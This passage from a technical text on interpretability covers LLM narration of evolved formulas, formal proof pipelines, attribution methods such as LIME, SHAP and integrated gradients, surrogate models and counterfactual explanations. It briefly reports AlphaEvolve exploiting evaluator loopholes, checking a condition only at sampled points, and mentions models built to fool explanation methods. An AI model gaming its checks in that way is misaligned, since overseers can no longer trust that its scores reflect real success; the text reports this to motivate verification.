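Another approach leaves the formula complicated and asks a language model to put it into words. Maddigan and colleagues built a chatbot that does this for evolved formulas that summarize data. In one example, evolution reduced 13 chemical measurements of Italian wines to two numbers. The first was simply the flavanoid content. The second, after simplification, was

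$$\sigma\big(\max(0,\, P - C)\big) \times (C + A + 0.595),$$

where $P$, $C$ and $A$ are proline, colour intensity and alcohol, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. So whenever colour intensity is higher than proline on these scales, the first factor is 0.5 and proline makes no difference.

When asked to explain this formula, the chatbot correctly named the three measurements. It then said that proline is an amino acid that contributes to the flavour and quality of wine, which it could have said about any formula containing proline. It didn't mention that proline sometimes drops out of this one. The researchers checked the chatbot's answers against the trees by hand and left a user study for later.

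EvoSpeak uses ChatGPT both to explain evolved formulas and to write new ones as starting points for evolution. The new formulas tended to be longer than randomly generated ones, which makes explanations more necessary. In Xu and colleagues' example, ChatGPT says one factory rule illustrates scheduling by slack and due dates, and that it "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The rule does use transport times, but it contains neither slack nor due dates.

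The sentence sounds like something a scheduling expert would say, so it is plausible in the sense used earlier, but it is not faithful. Xu and his co-authors say they judge the explanations qualitatively, partly for their fidelity to the underlying logic. They present this example as a success and report no ratings or error counts.

A simple program could have caught the mistake by checking whether every variable in the narration occurs in the formula. That check would not be enough, because a variable can occur without having any effect, as $NPT$ does when the formula multiplies it by zero. A better test is to change one variable, run the formula again, and see whether the decision changes as the narration predicts. Someone could also write a new rule from the narration alone and count how often it picks the same machine as the original. Formulas run in an instant, so these tests are quick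 and there is little reason to rely on how the narration sounds.

### Proving a result without explaining it

When a program produces a mathematical construction, people may care less about how the program works than about whether the construction is correct. A high score doesn't always establish that. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in evaluators, for instance when a condition was supposed to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points. A proof can show that the condition holds everywhere.

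The researchers built a pipeline of three systems and used it on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. As with Nikodym sets, smaller is better. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that constructs the set. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, worked out a formula for the set's size and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several grids. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

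In three dimensions the whole pipeline worked. For a grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, one of the constructions has at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 5$, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The proofs in three dimensions were mostly long but fairly elementary counting arguments. A computer can confirm every line of such an argument, and a mathematician can accept the result, without either the check or the line-by-line argument giving her a reason to expect this construction to be a good one. Lean also checks only the statement that someone wrote down, so a person still has to make sure it is the intended one.

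AlphaProof could translate a proof only if the proof was simple enough and Lean's mathematical library already contained every step it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand. The proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, which explained why the leftover term in the size grows like $p^{3/2}$ instead of following a simple polynomial. The mathematicians also recognized that, after a change of variables, the construction was identical to one that other mathematicians had already published, except on one three-dimensional slice of the grid.

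## Scoring the inputs: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

A neural network has no lines of code to read, but anyone who can run one can change its input and see how the output changes. Attribution methods use this kind of experiment to score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For example, they can score how much each word of a film review contributed to the network classifying the review as positive.

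"Contributed" can mean several things. Suppose a network has learned to compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 30\,x_1 x_2^2.$$

This has the same form as the kinetic energy formula, with $x_1$ as mass and $x_2$ as speed. When both inputs are 1, the output is 30. Most attribution methods compare the input with a **baseline**, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the method is scoring. Here both baseline inputs are 0, so the baseline output is 0. Four common methods score the two inputs as follows.

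| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 15 | 15 | 30 |

All four rows are correct, because each method defines contribution differently.

### Four definitions of contribution

The simplest method is to **remove one input at a time**. It sets the input to its baseline value $x_i'$, leaves everything else alone, and records how far the output drops:

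$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i').$$

Setting $x_1$ to 0 reduces the output from 30 to 0, and so does setting $x_2$ to 0, because the output needs both inputs. Each input therefore scores 30, and the scores add up to twice the output. The method can also give too little credit. If either of two inputs would be enough by itself, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

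**Gradient times input** multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The slopes at (1, 1) are $30x_2^2 = 30$ and $60x_1x_2 = 60$, so raising $x_1$ by 1% adds 0.3 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 1% adds about 0.6. The slopes are the right answer for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes.

The gradient can be a poor measure of how much an input contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

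Their own method, **integrated gradients**, avoids this by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adding up the slopes on the way:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, both inputs equal $\alpha$ when the move is a fraction $\alpha$ complete. The slopes there are $30\alpha^2$ and $60\alpha^2$, and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives scores of 10 and 20. During each tiny step, the output changes by the slope for $x_1$ times the distance $x_1$ moves, plus the same product for $x_2$. Each product is added to its own input's score, so the scores add up to the whole change in output, which is 30. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

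**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built them into a widely used method called SHAP. The idea is to switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds. If $x_1$ goes first, it adds nothing, and then $x_2$ adds 30. In the other order, $x_1$ adds the 30. The averages are 15 and 15. For $n$ inputs, the formula is

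$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$S$ is a set of other inputs that are already on, and $v(S)$ is the output with only those inputs on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before input $i$. Every order starts at the baseline's output and ends at the actual output, so the contributions in each order add up to 30, and their averages do too.

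The Shapley values would be the same for $30x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is not squared, because the procedure only sets $x_2$ to 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither. Integrated gradients also uses the values between 0 and 1, so squaring $x_2$ affects its result.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values on the grounds that no other scores of this additive kind have three reasonable properties. The scores add up to the output, absent inputs get nothing, and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that a method that always switches the inputs on in one fixed order also has all three properties. In the kinetic-energy example, that method could give $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ all 30. To rule it out, we must also require that inputs with interchangeable roles get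 equal scores.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs already have more than a million possible sets $S$, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple formula that imitates the model near one particular input. They called the method LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works in four steps:

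1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula $g$ to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

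where $D(z)$ is the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of parts in the formula, so that a person can take it in.

In the kinetic-energy example there are only four possible copies. The original gives 30 and the other three give 0. If every input switched off halves a copy's weight, the best fit is

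$$g = -13.3 + 20z_1 + 20z_2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. LIME would therefore score both inputs at 20. The formula gives 26.7 for the original instead of 30, because a straight line cannot match all four results. If all the copies had equal weight, the scores would be 15 each. If nearly all the weight were on the original and its closest neighbours, they would approach 30 each, as in the removal method. The user has to choose $\sigma$, and the model offers no guidance on what it should be.

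Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes this kind of fit produce Shapley values. These weights force the formula to be exact when all inputs are on and when all are off. In the example, the two coefficients must then add up to 30, and the error on the other two copies is smallest when both are 15.

LIME can reveal when a system gets a high score for the wrong reason. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This explanation can be tested by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

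LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it divides the input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch of the image is responsible, so a list of important patches cannot explain the label.

### Compared with what?

The baseline is easy to overlook because software often sets it to zeros. In the kinetic-energy example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) makes both integrated gradients and Shapley values give $x_1$ all 30 points and $x_2$ nothing. This is reasonable because the comparison is now with an object that has the same speed but no mass. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values are about 9.4 for $x_1$ and 16.9 for $x_2$, so the two inputs no longer get equal credit.

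Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a bank refuses someone a loan, the baseline could use the applicant's own age. Age would then score zero, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant can change.

However, a poorly chosen baseline can hide the most important input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, integrated gradients multiplies by their difference, which is zero, and attributes none of the model's warning to blood sugar, even though a level of 0 would kill the patient.

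The same thing happens with images. Software usually displays an image's attributions as a heat map, with brighter colours for higher-scoring pixels. A common method adds up each pixel's scores for red, green and blue and ignores the sign of the total, so the map doesn't show which pixels counted against the answer. With an all-black baseline, black pixels score zero, so a map for a picture of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Other baselines, such as a blurred copy of the picture or random noise, would give different maps, as would averaging over many baselines. The blurred copy, for example, tends to favour pixels that differ from their neighbours.

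This problem is harder for a self-taught chess program, because no chess position is an obvious stand-in for "nothing". An empty board never occurs in a game, and removing a king breaks the rules. The network may never have seen anything like these boards in training, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handles real positions.

SHAP's original definition is meant to avoid strange inputs. It treats a missing input as unknown and averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the known inputs. This can give credit to inputs that the model does not use. Suppose a model ignores $x$ and outputs $y^2$, and that in the data $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is 5. Learning that $x$ is 5 then reveals $y$ and raises the expected output, so $x$ gets half the credit. When Sundararajan and Najmi tried this version on a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs,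 the seven unused inputs received nonzero scores. Shapley values calculated from a fixed baseline gave those seven inputs zero.

One version measures what the model uses, and the other measures what each fact reveals. Someone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex needs the first, because the second could suggest that the model discriminates even if it never reads the column for sex.

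### The impossibility theorem

Even if income contributed five points to a loan applicant's credit score, earning more might not raise it. Suppose she earns \$50,000 and scores five points higher than a baseline applicant who earns nothing but is otherwise identical. Any method whose attributions add up to that difference must give income five points, whether the model's output is still rising at \$50,000 or peaked at \$40,000 and is falling.

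Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is **complete** if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is **linear** in their sense if, when a model only adds together separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.

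The theorem also needs three conditions:

- The inputs vary continuously.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich family, which can combine whatever behaviour the user is asking about with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Now suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases slightly, and decides by applying some rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the probability that she answers "rising" when the model is rising, and sensitivity the probability that she answers "falling" when it is falling, each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

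$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 and 0. Both strategies ignore the model, yet no rule that uses only the attribution has a better guarantee. The proof shows that, for any score a method might give, some rising model and some falling model share that score. The same argument works for any other pair of local behaviours, such as the output changing with an input or staying constant.

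"No better than guessing" is therefore a statement about the worst case, so Bilodeau and his co-authors also tested attributions on networks like those people train in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For individual inputs, they tested whether attributions could show which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The networks were small by today's standards, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived models.

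The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output responds. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to changes in a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real response. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group.

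Integrated gradients and Shapley values correctly divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, so the scores in the table aren't wrong. But it is a mistake to use them to predict what a change would do, which seems to be why many people look at them.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

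The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradient times input and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, has only seven inputs about criminal defendants, such as age and number of prior crimes. Even with so few inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in a given position less than 10% of the time across the top 11 positions.

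Results for images were more mixed. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches of pixels, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Random sampling is probably not the main cause of the disagreements, because the researchers used either enough samples for the results to stabilize or many more than earlier work had recommended.

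In a second study, about 25 people looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a developer can deliberately build a model so that methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

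*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to tolerate. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Training for agreement may also produce a different model from the one people wanted to understand.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, suggest that researchers instead report the choices behind each attribution, including the baseline, the path from it, and what it means for an input to be missing. They propose a ten-item checklist and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Reporting these choices seems the better remedy, because the four rows of the kinetic-energy table no longer look contradictory once someone adds the definitions. It is more work for readers,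 though, who have to decide which definition fits their question.

### The logical objection to Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can be misleading even when calculated exactly. They use a different test of what matters. A fact about an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other facts are. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

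For example, suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor or has no debts. An applicant with both a guarantor and debts gets the loan. The guarantor is sufficient for approval, so the debts are irrelevant in this sense. But if all four combinations of guarantor and debts are equally common, the Shapley values are $3/8$ for the guarantor and $-1/8$ for the debts. They add up to $1/4$, the difference between this applicant's result (approval counts as $1$) and the average approval rate of $3/4$.

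The problem can be more serious than a score of $-1/8$ for an irrelevant input. The follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one. A person who investigated the top-ranked input first could then start with an irrelevant one.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the debts did count against the applicant. Someone who knew about the debts but not the guarantor would have lowered their estimate of the chance of approval from $3/4$ to $1/2$, and the Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge. The definition of relevance has its own weakness, since it only records whether a fact is in one of the sets, not how much the fact matters. Still, if the applicant asks which facts secured her loan, the answer is the guarantor. The objection succeeds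 against anyone who presents Shapley values as an answer to that question.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty, especially for systems that keep retraining. Suppose a model receives a person's height in both centimetres and inches. Two equally accurate versions of the model might each rely on a different one. Any fixed ranking of the two inputs would then be wrong about at least one version, so the ranking has to change when the model retrains, or the inputs have to be left unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general form of this result, with a proof checked in Lean. So if an attribution changes between two versions of a self-evolving system, the system may have started solving the task differently, or it may only have switched between two inputs that carry the same information.

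### Agents and language models

An attribution explains one output, but an agent playing a game produces thousands of outputs, and it may make a move for the sake of a reward that comes much later. Researchers often present heat maps of the screen alongside a story about what the agent is trying to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed this practice and found that the stories were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. They used three kinds of heat map on agents playing Atari games, and tested the resulting claims by changing the game and observing how the agent behaved. For instance, if a map highlights the score display, one can change the displayed score and see whether the agent plays differently. They conclude that heat maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

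Language models also work in many steps, because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model reads a question about a train, writes that the journey takes three hours, and then works out the arrival time. The final answer depends directly on "three hours" and only indirectly on the distance and speed in the question. An attribution that links the final answer straight to the words in the question can miss this intermediate step.

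*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses the problem by connecting the steps in a graph and tracing influence back through the words the model has written. On two question-answering datasets, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The comparisons measured how the output changed when the researchers altered parts of the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that in such tests, a method's score can improve just because the altered prompt still contains more information.

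A language model may also have learned a fact in training, so it may still write a scientist's correct birthplace after the sentence stating it is removed from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited how much removing a sentence could reveal. This is another case of the removal method's weakness, that when either of two sources would be enough, both appear unimportant.

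One way to make the tests more meaningful is to train the model on the kinds of input changes they use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input, and only for kinds of change covered in the model's training. This removes the worry about unfamiliar inputs, but only developers can use the approach, because they control the training.

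Researchers have also applied SHAP to internal features, the patterns of activation inside a network, instead of to words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered each of 116 features and recorded the effect on the output. SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect, at 0.26 in one version of the experiment and 0.28 in another. In the first version, the scores gave almost no information about whether strengthening a feature would push the output up or down. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.41 for the weights of a simple linear classifier.

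## Simpler stand-in models and counterfactual explanations

An attribution explains one output, so understanding a model's general behavior would take a great many of them. A **global surrogate** is a simpler model that imitates the complex one across all its inputs. A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have reversed a single decision. Anyone who can run a model can produce either one without looking inside the model.

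### Training a surrogate and measuring agreement

The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests such as "is income above \$40,000?" that ends in an output. To build one for a lending model:

1. Collect many loan applications, real or invented.
2. Run the model on each application and record its decision.
3. Train a tree to predict those decisions. It doesn't matter at this stage whether the borrowers repaid.
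4. Compare the tree with the model on new applications.

The comparison normally uses the share of cases in which the two give the same output,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(s_i) = g(s_i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $g$ is the complex model, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, use this measure for evolved formulas that imitate a model near one input, much as LIME's linear formulas do. They say that a surrogate with a small error "understands" the complex model, which claims too much.

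Suppose a lender's model approves 95% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model 95% of the time, although it contains no tests and is wrong about all the refusals, the decisions people most want explained.

Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and the original model wouldn't show that they work in the same way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could match the model's predictions fairly well by using race. Someone who relied on the surrogate would then wrongly conclude that the original model used race too. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score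 that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can say only that it may not use race directly.

Anyone with access to the model can easily test this by changing only the race on a prisoner's record and running both models again. The surrogate's prediction may change, but the original model's will not.

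### VIPER

A system that acts is harder to imitate because its choices affect which situations come next. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is called a **policy**. A tree trained only on an expert's games has examples only of positions the expert reaches, so after one mistake it may face a position unlike any of them. An older method called DAGGER addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the expert would have done in each position the tree reaches.

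Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAGGER with a method called VIPER, which also takes into account how much each decision matters. It starts from a neural network that has already learned the task:

1. Let the network play, and record each state $s$ with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state the weight
$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$
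where $V(s)$ is the future reward the network expects if it plays its own way, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it expects if it takes action $a$ first. The weight is the cost of the worst possible choice.
3. Draw a sample of the recorded states, favouring those with high weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree play, record which action the network would take in each state the tree reaches, and add these examples to the data.
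5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the best tree.

In the video game Pong, nearly any paddle movement will do while the ball is travelling away, so those states have little weight. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions) that earned a perfect score of 21 on Atari Pong, whereas DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. A tree with one test and two actions was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The tree for controlling the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

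The weighting improves the tree's performance but can make it a worse explanation of the network. VIPER gives little weight to disagreements that barely affect the score, so a tree could match the network's score while often choosing different moves. In Atari Pong, the network takes the screen as input, while the tree takes a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree can't show how the network finds the ball.

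A stand-in model can score as well as the original network and still behave differently. In a toy version of Pong, a network and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it both played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program called Z3 to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that it could. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and might miss. The original network handled that case correctly, so anyone using the tree to predict the network's weaknesses would have found one it didn't have.

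The researchers fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and Z3 proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The network might have had failures of its own, but they couldn't tell. Anyone who wants to play toy Pong can use the repaired tree instead of the network, in which case the tree makes the decisions and its faithfulness to the network no longer matters.

### What readable policies can do now

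A person may still be unable to follow the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER grows trees too deep for people to work through by hand. This seems a little harsh for a single move, because the trees in the Pong comparison were at most 16 levels deep, so a patient reader could trace one move through at most 16 tests. Learning how the 769-node tree plays in general would be much harder.

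*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires. *SPOT* (2025) explains that searching directly for a good tree is difficult because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead cuts branches from a finished tree and measures the performance after each cut, which takes less computation.

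The broadest comparison is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 small policies, in the form of trees, linear formulas and very small networks, to imitate neural networks. They then rewrote the policies as plain Python, with every calculation spelled out. They measured how long each policy took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size of its code, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. No people took part, so these are estimates of readability, although they broadly match earlier studies with users.

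Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and the half-cheetah task, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The policy with the best balance of reward and readability was a tree on Pong but a small neural network on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. On Pong, policies had to be reasonably simple to succeed at all, perhaps because simpler ones generalize better.

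Other researchers skip the neural policy and have a language model write the program. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) evolved Python programs for Lunar Lander and a car-racing game. GPT-4o-mini received the parent programs, their scores and pictures of their behavior, which showed details such as where a lander crashed. With a limit of 2,000 requests to the model, the programs performed comparably to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write strategies for multiplayer games, which were also competitive with the usual methods.

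*AutoHarness* (2026) tested a more demanding substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote Python programs that played 16 single-player text games without a language model. They beat GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting on three games, lost on five and tied on eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about \$640. The approach was much harder to apply to two-player games, because a program has to reason about its opponent.

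Readers of such programs may still want help. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns factory-scheduling programs with conditions such as

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0.$$

If the condition holds, the factory gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. $AO$ reflects how many operations are available and $ST$ reflects how much their durations vary, so the condition is more likely to hold when many operations of similar length are waiting. A language model can put this into words. The paper suggests checking that the model's explanation mentions only quantities in the program and gets each plus or minus sign right.

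### The nearest input with a different output

A rejected loan applicant may not care about the lender's whole policy. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her the smallest change that would have led to approval. If $x$ is her application, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output she wants, they look for a new application $x'$ that solves

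$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalizes an output that differs from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the new application is from the old one. In practice, a program solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Suppose a lender approves an application if twice the income minus the debt is at least 5, with both measured in units of \$10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 4.

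| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | Refused |
| Earn 0.5 more | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | Approved |
| Owe 1 less | 3 | 1 | 5 | Approved |
| Earn 0.4 more, owe 0.2 less | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5 | Approved |
| Borrow 1 to earn 0.5 more | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | Refused |

Which successful change is "smallest" depends on $d$. If $d$ adds up the sizes of the changes, earning 0.5 more is the nearest answer. If it squares them first, the mixed answer wins, because squaring favours several small changes over one large one. Wachter and colleagues recommend

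$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the typical distance of people's values for input $k$ from the median. This formula tends to change only a few inputs and counts a change as small if people vary a lot on that input. If $\text{MAD}$ is 1 for income and 4 for debt, the distances are $0.5/1 = 0.5$ and $1/4 = 0.25$, so the applicant should pay off debt.

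A program can also find answers that nobody could use. In an experiment with a network that predicts law students' grades, one choice of distance led to suggested grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Image classifiers have a related problem, because a change too slight for people to notice can reverse the output, and the altered picture may be unlike any real photograph. Other answers are realistic but require a change the person cannot make. For some of the Black students in the data, the program's answer was that they would have an average predicted grade if they had a different test score and were white.

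Those students can't act on that answer, but it shows that the network's treatment of them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one way to change the result.

The method also treats inputs as independent. As the last row of the table shows, the applicant might have to borrow \$10,000 for a car to take the better-paid job, and her score would then still be 4. Rudin adds that the best answer is the one the applicant would find least burdensome, which the lender doesn't know. The applicant may not know either until she has tried to get a raise.

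Counterfactuals are much easier to check than surrogates, because a single run of the model is enough. But the check covers only that one input and that version of the model. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising her income to 3.5, and in the meantime the lender's system retrains itself and raises the threshold to 6. She scores 5 and the lender refuses her again, even though the explanation was correct when she received it. The lender could promise to honour the old answer for a year, but the calculation itself doesn't guarantee that the answer will hold.

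### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models from the start instead of explaining complex ones with surrogates. A completely faithful surrogate would make the original unnecessary, and with any other surrogate, people have two models to troubleshoot and can't tell when the explanation is wrong. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income, she says complex models usually aren't much more accurate, so they don't justify these problems.

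Her best-known example is a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. On that data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. This is a limited comparison, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if it weren't secret. She also cites studies in which standard and readable machine learning methods did about equally well at predicting reoffending, and a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which readable models matched the complex ones.

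She has a theoretical reason to expect this. A limited set of data often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large, varied collection of models probably includes a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computation and expert time. CORELS penalizes each rule, much as length penalties work in genetic programming, and it needed less than a minute to prove that its list was the best possible for the Florida data, though larger problems can be much harder.

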